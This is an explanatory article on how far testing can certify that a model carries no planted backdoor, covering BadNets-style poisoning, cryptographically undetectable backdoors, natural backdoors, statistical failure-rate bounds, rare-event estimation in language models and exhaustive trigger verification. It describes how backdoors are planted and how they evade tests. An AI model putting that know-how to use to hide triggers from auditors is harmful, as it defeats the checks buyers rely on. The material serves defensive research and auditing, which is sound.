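# How much testing can show that a deployed model has no planted backdoor

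## Planted defects, test budgets and what a certificate says

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, often millions of numbers, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the behaviour line by line, so a person who controls part of the training can add something the buyer never asked for. A backdoor, or trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present, such as a visual pattern or a phrase. Buyers want to rule out backdoors before they use a model, but they have a limited test budget, which is the number of queries, labelled examples, comparison models and hours of computing available to them.

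### The stop sign with a yellow square

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They trained a neural network to find traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They added copies of stop-sign images to its training set of US road images, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on each sign, and labelled these copies as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the same network trained without the altered images. Gu and colleagues then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

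Few buyers would worry about a loss of 0.7 points, and the attacker counts on that. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the buyer sends out a description of the network, gets the weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on a private set of examples reaches a target. The attacker therefore has to keep accuracy on ordinary inputs high. A clean test set, which is a standard collection of labelled inputs without triggers, measures the behaviour the attacker has tried to preserve. With a flower sticker as the trigger, average clean accuracy even rose slightly, to 90.2%. The averages hide some damage, since accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the yellow-square network. But a buyer could see that drop only by comparing the network with an honestly trained version, and even then might attribute it to an unlucky training run. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits,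 the backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes lowered it.

### Triggers, natural faults and access

The 90.3% is an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. It depends on which inputs one counts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme, describes triggers that work only on one class of object, only in one part of the image or only in one colour, so a tester who held the right sticker against the wrong kind of sign would see nothing unusual.

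Formally, a trigger is a yes/no rule over inputs, and both Gu and colleagues and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) define it that way. For a sticker on an image, the triggered input has a simple form:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image, δ is the pattern, m is a mask of values between 0 and 1 that determines which pixels the pattern replaces, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Other definitions are looser. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains the model and produces a secret key, and the second uses the key to turn any input into a nearby input on which the model gives the opposite answer. Triggered inputs then need not share any visible pattern, so a search for one common patch could miss the backdoor.

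An injected defect is a fault that somebody put into a model on purpose, and a backdoor is the main case. Training can also produce faults that work in much the same way without an attacker. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 such faults, at least one in every model. They call these faults natural backdoors and trace them mainly to the composition of the training data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes the same phenomenon in language models that process code, where the trigger is a feature that happened to occur with one label in clean training data.

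Natural faults make planted ones harder to detect. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of the TrojAI competition had natural faults that were hard to tell from injected backdoors, and that many detectors raised false alarms over them. In a later round, Reese and colleagues found that planted triggers almost always worked, while patches of the same form that they optimised against the models succeeded at most 80% of the time. That gap may not hold elsewhere, since Tao and colleagues report a natural patch with a success rate above 90%, and the models in the later round were trained against manipulated inputs, which ordinary downloaded models often are not.

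Bad training and adversarial examples also look like backdoors from the outside. A network that keeps confusing two classes may just be badly trained. An adversarial example is an input altered after training to fool an untampered model. Many adversarial alterations work on only one input, whereas Tao and colleagues require a backdoor's transformation to change the model's classification of most inputs of the targeted kind while a human still sees the original object. The boundary is still blurred, because some adversarial patterns work across many images.

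What a tester can find also depends on access. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and sees outputs, which may be class probabilities or only the final answer. White-box access adds the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes. Here both terms describe the tester's access. Much of the literature on attacks, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, uses them for the attacker's access instead, so results are easy to misread.

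### How a defect gets in

An attacker has several points of entry:

- Poisoned data. The attacker adds or relabels training examples, as in the traffic-sign case. For language models the poison can enter the first large body of training text, the later fine-tuning examples, or the human preference ratings that developers use to shape a model's answers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* draws this channel narrowly: the trigger rule may influence training only through the labels.
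- The settings and randomness of training. Gu and colleagues allow their attacker to change settings such as the learning rate. Goldwasser and colleagues need less: their malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses.
- Edited weights. Somebody with access to the finished model changes the numbers directly. Reese and colleagues describe one such attack on two language models that needed only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts, and often reached a success rate near 100%.
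- A changed architecture. The attacker builds the trigger recogniser into the structure of the network, for example into a doctored activation function. Reese and colleagues consider this comparatively easy to discover, since a buyer can compare the structure with the published design.

Some attacks leave a model's data and weights untouched. In *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), the attacker places a wrapper around a deployed model. The wrapper transforms inputs to exploit biases the model already has. An inspection of the model for tampering would correctly find nothing, but its users would still be exposed.

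### Four questions behind the word "clean"

A buyer who asks whether a model is clean may want to know any of these:

- How often does the model fail on inputs from a stated distribution?
- Does any trigger exist?
- Can somebody with given means find a working trigger?
- How probable is it that somebody tampered with this particular model?

The answers to these questions can differ for a single model. Tao and colleagues downloaded a normally trained copy of VGG16, a well-known image classifier, from the website of PyTorch, a software library. They found a patch of roughly 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9% of the image, that makes the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, to one chosen class. The patch adds almost nothing to the failure rate on ordinary photographs, because a photograph will hardly ever contain that exact pattern by chance.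 Yet people with the weights and a small number of sample images can find such a trigger. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the model.

The traffic-sign network differs on the last point, since Gu and colleagues certainly tampered with it. Its failure rate depends on which roads it is used on. If one stop sign in 10,000 carries a yellow square by accident, the backdoor causes about 9 errors per 100,000 stop signs. Those would be hard to notice among the ordinary errors, because the network also gets about 12% of clean stop signs wrong. On a road where the attacker has put yellow Post-its on the stop signs, the failure rate is 90%.

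Finding a working trigger shows that one exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the search may have been too short or aimed at the wrong kind of pattern. A working trigger is also only weak evidence of tampering when normally trained models have triggers too. Tampering can also leave no trigger, if an attacker poisons the training data but the model doesn't learn the trigger from it.

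The probability that a model has been tampered with also depends on how common tampering is (the base rate). Suppose a detector misses 10% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of the models on offer have a backdoor, a flagged model has one with probability 90%. If one model in a hundred does, the probability is about 8%. Testing a single model, however extensively, can't establish the base rate.

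### The parts of a certificate

A certificate states that a named kind of defect is absent or rare, along with its assumptions and its probability of being wrong. To be complete, it must specify the class of defect, the source of the probability, the chance of error, the test budget and the tester's access to the model.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε independent random inputs are enough to expose a defect, where ε is the probability that a random input sets it off and η is the chance of missing it that the tester will accept. For a defect that shows on one input in 1,000 and a 5% chance of missing it, m is 2,996. After a test without failures, the tester can state: "If at least one input in 1,000 from this distribution made the model visibly fail, a test of this size would have exposed it with a probability of at least 95%."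 The defect class is visible failure on at least 0.1% of inputs, and the probability comes from the random draw of inputs. The test requires only black-box access and a way to recognise wrong answers.

The statement is meaningless unless it specifies the distribution. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then driven in a snowy region. The test distribution (the mix of inputs in testing) differs from the deployment distribution (the mix of inputs in use). With a backdoor, the attacker can make this difference as large as they like, because they may choose some of the inputs in use.

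The source of the probability is probably what readers most easily overlook. A figure of 95% may refer to random inputs to one model or to a random choice among models, and neither figure can be converted into the other. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a white-box method that reads the weights of a fine-tuned language model without running it. The method ranked the exact trigger token (a token is a word or piece of a word) first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Even if these 14 models were a random sample of all attacks, a method that misses 19% of backdoors would still get 14 out of 14 about one time in twenty. Attackers do not sample at random, and the paper itself describes its rule as not safe.

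Some certificates involve no chance of error if the method of proof is sound. An exhaustive check, for example, covers every trigger in a family, such as all patches of a given size and shape. The certificate applies only to that narrow class of defects, so it does not cover a slightly larger patch.

### Inspection before use and screening during use

All of this concerns inspecting a model before anyone relies on it. TrojAI concentrated on that task because many organisations get finished models from outside and never see the training data. Screening during use instead examines each input as it arrives, or the model's response to it, and tries to stop inputs that contain a trigger. STRIP, an early method that Reese and colleagues describe, blends the incoming image with others and measures how much the model's answers vary. If a trigger overrides everything else in the picture, the answer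 hardly changes.

An attacker must eventually present the trigger to a screener, whereas an inspector has to search for it without knowing what it looks like. But a screener can fail during an attack, and a working filter does not show that the model behind it is free of defects. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The defence requires a known limit on how far triggered inputs differ from ordinary ones, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can prepare a trigger that survives it.

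Researchers hold four views on what inspection before use can achieve. Advocates of random testing draw inputs from a stated distribution and bound how often the model fails on such inputs, whatever the cause. Advocates of exhaustive checks name a family of triggers and try to prove that none of them works. Builders of detectors measure miss and false-alarm rates on planted-defect benchmarks, which are collections of models whose makers know which ones have a backdoor, and use those rates to judge new models. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions and for particular training methods, that no efficient inspection can detect some backdoors, even if the tester can read all the weights.

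## Testing on random inputs bounds how often a model fails

The simplest test of a model is to run it on many random inputs and count the failures. This gives a bound on how often the model fails, without any assumptions about the model. The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights or possible inputs, and it covers faults whether they come from an attacker, poor data or bad luck. The tester also knows before starting how likely the bound is to be wrong.

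### When every test passes

Suppose a model fails on a share ε of the inputs in some distribution. One random input then passes with probability 1 − ε, and m independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − ε)^m. The tester wants this probability to be at most η, the accepted chance of missing the fault:

(1 − ε)^m ≤ η

Taking logarithms gives m ≥ ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − ε)). Because −ln(1 − ε) is larger than ε, ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough. Srivastava uses this second formula.

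For 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is 2.996. Rounding up to 3 gives the rule of three, which states that after m tests without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/m with 95% confidence. So 10,000 passes bound the rate at 0.03%, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million passes. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%. Raising the confidence therefore takes fairly few extra tests compared with lowering the bound tenfold, which always takes ten times as many tests.

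Evaluators sometimes report a test with no failures as if the failure rate were zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no misgrading by a language model in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the model could still misgrade as often as about once in 930 runs.

### When some tests fail

Clopper and Pearson published the exact bound for k failures in 1934. Their upper limit is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures in m tests would have a probability of exactly η:

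Σ C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(m−i) = η, summed over i = 0, …, k

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of m. At any higher rate, so few failures would be less probable than η. With k = 0 the sum reduces to (1 − p)^m = η, the zero-failure bound. For 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, the limits are:

| Failures in 10,000 tests | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.047% |
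| 2 | 0.063% |
| 5 | 0.105% |
| 10 | 0.170% |

Statistical software often returns a two-sided interval instead, which allows half the error probability at each end. Its upper limit after zero failures is 3.7/m.

Ordinary errors make rare faults much harder to detect. In the earlier example, where one stop sign in 10,000 has a stray yellow square, a tester would need tens of millions of signs to distinguish the backdoor's extra errors from chance variation in the ordinary ones, even if the tester knew the network's exact error rate on clean signs. Defining the failure narrowly, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, helps only if the tester has guessed what the attacker wants.

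These formulas also assume that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. Someone who sees a failure and carries on until the figures look acceptable has a larger chance of error than the stated one. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to stop early without this problem. His sequential probability ratio test compares an acceptable failure rate p₀ with an unacceptable rate p₁. After n inputs with k failures, the tester computes

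Λ = k ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − k) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Λ rises with each failure and falls with each pass. The tester rejects the model if Λ reaches ln((1 − β)/α), accepts it if Λ falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and keeps testing in between. The chance of rejecting a model with failure rate p₀ is about α, and of accepting one with failure rate p₁ about β.

If p₀ is one in 10,000, p₁ is one in 1,000 and both error chances are 5%, the two thresholds are ±2.94. Each failure adds 2.30 to the running total and each pass subtracts 0.0009, so the tester accepts the model after about 3,270 passes with no failures. A single failure postpones acceptance to about 5,800 tests, and the tester rejects the model if it fails twice in the first 1,800 or so. A model that fails on one input in 20 is usually rejected within the first hundred tests. A fixed plan of 2,996 tests that allows no failures would be slightly shorter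 for a model that passes every test, but it would reject a model with an acceptable failure rate of one in 10,000 about 26% of the time.

### Where the inputs come from

The bound holds if the tester draws inputs independently, after the model is final, from the distribution that matters. Standard test sets often meet none of these conditions.

If a test set is public, developers can train on it, knowingly or not, and an attacker can check that a backdoored model passes it before delivery. A model that has memorised the answers to 10,000 public questions passes all of them, however often it fails on other questions.

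Reusing a test on several models makes it more likely that a bad one passes. Suppose a buyer runs the same zero-failure test on 20 candidate models, each with exactly the failure rate the test is meant to exclude. Each has a 5% chance of passing. If the models fail on unrelated inputs, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes and the buyer chooses it. Dividing η by 20 corrects for this but requires about twice as many tests. The correction doesn't help if developers fix a model's failures on a test set and then test it on the same set again, because the inputs are no longer independent of the model.

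Related inputs provide less information about a model than the same number of independent inputs. Ten thousand video frames from ten car journeys may provide little more information than ten independent tests if all the frames from one journey share the same weather and roads.

If no input is more than c times as frequent in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most c times the rate in testing. With c = 100, a bound of 0.03% in testing becomes 3% in deployment. If a kind of input never occurs in testing, such as Srivastava's snowy roads, no value of c is large enough and the test gives no bound.

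### The older argument from software reliability

Aviation engineers have also faced the difficulty of testing for rare failures. Around 1990, flight-critical parts of a commercial aircraft usually had to have a failure probability of at most one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion flights without a failure, which is 30 billion hours or about 3.4 million years. A thousand test rigs running at once would still need 3,400 years.

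Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method avoids the need for this much testing. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that engineers find and fix during development, also need excessive testing. They also found that experiments cannot justify assuming that redundant programs fail independently at very low rates. If three separately written programs each failed once in 1,000 runs, and their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion runs. To confirm that independence, testers would have to observe joint failures that almost never happen. Cross-checking several machine learning models against each other has the same problem, particularly if the models learned from overlapping data.

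Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made a similar argument about software that needs ultra-high dependability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Yet according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for systems at its most demanding safety level, even though another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

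### What a prior adds

The 95% in the rule of three means that a model with a failure rate of 3/m or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular model has a low failure rate. To calculate that probability, the tester needs a prior, a probability assigned before the test.

Suppose a model either never fails or fails on one input in 1,000, and it passes 2,996 tests. A tester who began with a 50% probability that the model was faulty would now put it at 4.8%. Given the same results, a tester who began at 90% would be at 31%, and one who began at 1% would be at 0.05%.

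A tester without such background might start by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable. If the first m inputs all pass, the probability that the next n also pass is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). After 10,000 passes, the chance that the next 10,000 inputs all pass is therefore about 50%, and the chance that the next million all pass is about 1%.

Stronger priors give stronger conclusions, but nearly all of the confidence then comes from the prior rather than the tests. Suppose a tester uses a standard family of priors (beta distributions whose density is highest at zero) and wants to conclude with 95% probability that the failure rate is below one in a million after only 10,000 passes. The tester must have put that probability at 94.95% before running any tests, and that figure needs support from other evidence. For accidental failures, this could be the record of earlier models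 built by the same process and used in the same way. For a backdoor, the prior depends on who had access to the data and the training run, and on how often people in that position tamper. A supplier's good record with accidental failures is weak evidence about either.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Language models handle so many queries that even very low failure rates matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harm rate of one in a million produces about one harmful output a day in a service with a million daily queries. Several methods try to estimate such rates from far fewer samples than direct testing would need, but each relies on an assumption to make up for the missing tests.

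Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the first benchmark for estimating how often a model produces a rare output. They tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be the model's top prediction, using eight distributions of random text and three small language models with one, two and four layers. They chose tokens with a true frequency between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples. Each method had a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

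Importance sampling did best. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q that makes failures more frequent than they are under the original distribution p, then weights each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the change. A failing input that is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p counts as a thousandth of a failure. The weighted average is correct in principle, but the tester has to find failing inputs first, and if the search finds none, the estimate is zero.

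Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding an input on which the model fails. Their main version records the model's internal activations on n random inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines the parts into n² artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The method performed worse than importance sampling on this benchmark, but it should do better in some cases. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, it is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random immediately gives the right probability.

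In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same benchmark to test a method that splits a rare event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the algorithm discards the activations furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest and makes small random changes to the copies. Its estimates were less biased than those from Wu and Hilton's activation method, which tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest tokens. A cautious auditor may still prefer overestimates, and the activation method did better when the scoring rule penalized underestimates heavily. The staged method assumes that a fitted statistical distribution describes the model's real activations, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to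 any possible text. Parulekar and Liu tested it only on these tiny models, and they say it is not a way to certify safety.

A second group of methods keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's random choice of words leads to a bad answer. Testing one answer per prompt can be badly misleading. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model trained to refuse them. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable next word, but when it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To estimate such rates, the researchers shift the model's activations towards unsafe behaviour, sample from the altered model and reweight the results. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer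 that the original can. Mixing in some of the original model ensures this in theory, but a small sample can still miss a kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces.

Reichherzer and colleagues make failures common by reversing the fine-tuning that suppressed them. They compare the probabilities that the model gives each next token before and after fine-tuning, and push them back past the starting point:

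ln p_α = ln p_before + α (ln p_before − ln p_after) − ln Z

The formula gives the fine-tuned model at α = −1 and the earlier model at α = 0, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. One test model was supposed to compare two secret codes without leaking timing information, and 2,000 attempts typically showed no failure. At α = 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts. The token probabilities in those failures also show how fast the failure rate changes with α, so the rate at α = −1 can be estimated by extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method requires all the token probabilities from both versions of the model, and it assumes that the line stays roughly straight.

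Two 2026 papers also study fixed prompts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* again uses importance sampling from a less safe model. Liu, Didier and colleagues, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and concentrate the sampling on unfinished answers that look likely to end badly. All these methods can estimate very accurately how a model responds to a prompt without a backdoor's trigger, but that doesn't show what the model does when the trigger is present.

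Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts instead. They measure the probability p that each test query produces the bad behaviour and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). In many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, at least among the highest scores. They therefore fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the highest p in a much larger set. From 100 to 1,000 test queries about dangerous substances, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

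This method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the worst queries follow the same pattern as the less bad ones. A backdoor breaks the second assumption. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) analyses a mixture in which a small share of inputs belongs to a separate, more dangerous group. If that share is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries misses the group 99.9% of the time, and the fitted line then describes only the ordinary queries. Ten million queries in deployment would contain about ten from the dangerous group.

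### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Every bound so far applies to inputs drawn from a distribution, but an attacker can choose inputs without drawing from it. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a backdoor triggered by one secret string of three tokens. There are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ such strings, so a random one is the trigger with probability 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. To hit it with 95% probability, the tester needs about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ random tries, which would take almost 12 years at a million queries a second. If the trigger works anywhere in a text, a random prompt of 1,000 tokens contains nearly 1,000 three-token strings, but the tester still needs about 370 billion prompts.

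Testing 10,000 random strings without a failure gives a valid upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for random strings. The true rate is billions of times lower, but an attacker who types the three trigger tokens gets a failure every time or nearly every time. Testers can choose their queries instead of drawing them at random, but mathematicians have proved lower bounds on the number of queries needed in that case too.

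Wu and Hilton suggest using rare-event estimates against hidden behaviour. The tester would construct a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. For the three-token string, the estimator would have to detect a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 100,000 times lower than anything in their benchmark. Importance sampling would have to find the string. Activation extrapolation wouldn't need to find it, but would probably have nothing to extrapolate from if the backdoor leaves the activations unchanged until all three tokens are present.

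A tester can also make the attack part of each trial. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, do this for attacks that alter an image slightly to make a classifier fail. They run a named attack on each of n images and count those that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They then use a slightly widened binomial formula to calculate the probability of so few failures if the true failure rate under attack were above a limit α. They search for the attack settings that make this probability highest, and certify the model only if it is still below ζ, the accepted chance of certifying an unsafe model. With 1,000 images, α = 10% and ζ = 5%, a model passes if the attack succeeds on at most about 80 images.

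This certificate covers a whole population of images, but only for the named attack at a stated strength. It could be useful for backdoors if the buyer already suspected a particular trigger. Testing the model on 1,000 stop signs with a yellow square added to each would bound the square's success rate quite tightly, but would not bound the success rate of a different trigger, such as a flower sticker.

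None of this affects the bound for accidental failures, because no one selects the inputs that cause them. The bound also covers triggers that are common in ordinary traffic. An attacker who poisons training data to influence other people's conversations cannot type the trigger for them, so the trigger has to be something ordinary users already write, such as a product name. If one request in 1,000 contains the name and the backdoor works 90% of the time, testing about 3,300 ordinary requests gives a 95% chance of exposing it, assuming the tester recognises every bad answer. A slanted product recommendation is harder to spot than a misread stop sign, and a tester who notices only one in ten slanted recommendations would need about 33,000 requests.

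## Ruling out every trigger of a stated kind

If testers could bound the success rate of every possible sticker, they wouldn't have to guess which one the attacker chose. Nobody can do this for all conceivable triggers, but testers can sometimes do it for a family of triggers they have described precisely.

Let Z be the family, and let g(z) be the attack success rate of a candidate trigger z on inputs from a stated distribution. The tester picks a threshold θ, such as 90%, and tries to establish that

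g(z) < θ for every z in Z

This claim bounds the success rate of the most successful trigger in Z, whereas random testing bounds an average over inputs. The claim therefore holds whichever trigger in Z the attacker picks, as long as the attacker adds it to inputs from the stated distribution.

If the family of triggers is small, the tester can try every member. For example, a language model might have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the family might be all triggers that consist of one token at the end of a prompt. The tester tries each token on two random prompts. A token that triggers the bad behaviour at least 90% of the time has at most a 1% chance of failing on both. So 100,000 queries are enough to rule out such triggers with 99% confidence, if the tester recognises the bad behaviour. The same method takes 5 billion queries for triggers of two tokens and 250 trillion for triggers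 of three.

Even very small image triggers are too numerous to list. A greyscale patch of 3 by 3 pixels can sit in 676 positions on an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Each of its nine pixels can take 256 values, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ combinations of patch and position. A certificate for this family therefore has to rule out huge groups of patches at once.

### Checking all patches against a few images

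Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, rule out a family of triggers in small image classifiers, using white-box access. The family contains every patch of a given shape that covers the same pixels with the same pattern in every image. They run the test separately for each label an attacker might target. In each round of the test, the algorithm draws K random images and checks whether any single patch makes the network assign that label to all K.

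The algorithm checks the patch positions one at a time. It treats the pixels under the patch as unknowns between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and leaves the rest of each image unchanged. Then it applies abstract interpretation, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. This gives lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, that hold whatever the patch contains. Suppose that on one image the target label's score can never exceed 2.1, while another label's score never drops below 2.4. No patch at this position works on that image, so none can work on all K images, and the algorithm moves to the next position. If this quick check doesn't rule out the position, a constraint solver looks for one set of pixel values that could satisfy the conditions for all K images.

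The ranges always contain the true values, so if the solver proves that there is no solution, no patch at that position fools the network on all K images. But the ranges are often wider than necessary, so a patch the solver finds may not work on the real network. The algorithm therefore tests the patch and, if it fails, searches for a working one by numerical optimisation. A round ends as safe if the solver has proved that no patch can fool the network on all K images, as unsafe if the algorithm has found one that does, and otherwise as undecided.

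A single safe round is weak evidence, because even a trigger with a 90% success rate often fails on one image of the group. But such a trigger limits how often rounds can end safely. Suppose the family contains a trigger z with g(z) ≥ θ. The images are independent, so z fools all K of them with probability

g(z)^K ≥ θ^K

Other patches may fool the same images, which can only increase the chance that some patch does. So if such a trigger exists, a round ends safely with a probability of at most 1 − θ^K. If the true probability of a safe round is higher than that, no patch in the family reaches θ. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, θ^K is 59%, so the tester has to show that more than 41% of rounds end safely.

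Pham and Sun use Wald's sequential test to decide this. They count undecided rounds as not safe, so loose bounds can prevent certification but cannot produce a false certificate. If a round finds a patch that also reaches θ on the whole test set, the algorithm stops and reports it.

In the worked example, the network classifies handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of ten neurons each. With θ = 0.9, K = 5 and a 1% chance of error, the test certified target label 0 after 95 rounds (475 image draws). The stopping rule allows no fewer rounds, so every round must have ended safely. Label 2 took 188 rounds, and by the same rule 55 of them did not end safely. Running ten tests, one per label, doesn't raise the chance of passing a backdoored network, because such a network passes only if the test for the attacker's target label goes wrong. The sequential test has a small margin around its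 threshold, so the 1% strictly applies to triggers that succeed at least 90.3% of the time.

With K = 1, a patch that fools the one image often exists. Few rounds then end safely, and the tester learns nothing. A larger K makes it harder for any patch to fool the whole group, but each round may take longer. Raising K or lowering θ also makes θ^K smaller, so the tester must show that nearly all rounds end safely, which takes more rounds. The table gives the fewest rounds that the stopping rule allows for four settings, and the average running time per label for two networks, one with 30 hidden neurons and one with 250.

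| θ | K | θ^K | Fewest rounds | Time, 30 neurons | Time, 250 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 59% | 95 | 32 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 150 | 47 minutes | 8.2 hours |
| 0.8 | 5 | 33% | 155 | 56 minutes | 9.2 hours |
| 0.8 | 10 | 11% | 206 | 69 minutes | 10 hours (the limit) |

A threshold of 90% doesn't rule out a trigger that works 85% of the time, which would be nearly as useful to an attacker. But for some of these networks, the test can't rule out triggers at much lower thresholds. With θ = 0.5 and K = 5, about 97% of rounds would have to end safely, whereas only 71% did for label 2 in the worked example.

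### Which networks passed

Pham and Sun collected 51 networks, most of them tiny. Forty-five had three to five hidden layers with 10 to 50 neurons per layer, three were larger networks of the same type, and three were convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition. In a preliminary experiment, they checked for each network and each of the ten labels whether a single 3-by-3 patch could make the network assign that label to all of 100 fixed images. They ruled this out in 455 of 510 cases, including all those with the six larger networks. This is a much weaker claim than the full certificate. A trigger with a 95% success rate would fool all 100 randomly chosen images only about 0.6% of the time, so this check would nearly always miss it.

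The full test took so much computation that they ran it on only six of the small networks, with a limit of two or ten hours per label. With the best setting, K = 5 and θ = 0.9, it certified three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. At θ = 0.8, many runs reached the time limit without a decision. One network with five layers of 50 neurons reached the limit in every setting. It used the tanh activation function, for which the bounds tend to be looser. In another tanh network, the algorithm found patches for two labels that worked at least 80% of the time, so that network can't be certified at θ = 0.8, even though it was trained only on clean data.

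The method also finds planted triggers. Pham and Sun trained 45 networks on data in which a fifth of the images had a white square in one corner. The backdoor worked in 33 of them, and the search recovered the exact white square in all 33, in 50 seconds on average. They had made the search easier by selecting images on which the square triggered the backdoor.

Better software may extend the method to larger networks, but the method also has limits in principle. A verifier checks a model's robustness on one image by searching for a small change that alters the answer. To check for a backdoor, it must search for a trigger and establish that the trigger works across inputs, which puts one search inside another. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that this makes the problem harder in the worst case when the trigger's pixels come from a fixed list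 of values. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no method can solve it with a manageable number of robustness checks. Particular networks may still be easy to check, as some of Pham and Sun's were.

A proof about a network's mathematics may also not hold for the software that runs the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that leading verifiers did not cover all possible executions in several deployment environments.

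### Certifying small, robust triggers

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) defines the family by how a trigger behaves instead of by its shape. This certified backdoor detector covers triggers that change an image only slightly and still work when random noise is added. It assumes one trigger and one target class but allows the attacker full control over training. The tester needs a small set of clean images, the model's final answers and enough knowledge of its architecture to train similar models.

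CBD first takes one correctly classified image from each class. It makes 1,024 copies of each image, adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the pixels, and records the share of copies that the model assigns to each class. It then averages each class's share over all the images. The largest average is the local dominant probability. For a ten-class model, this takes about 10,000 queries.

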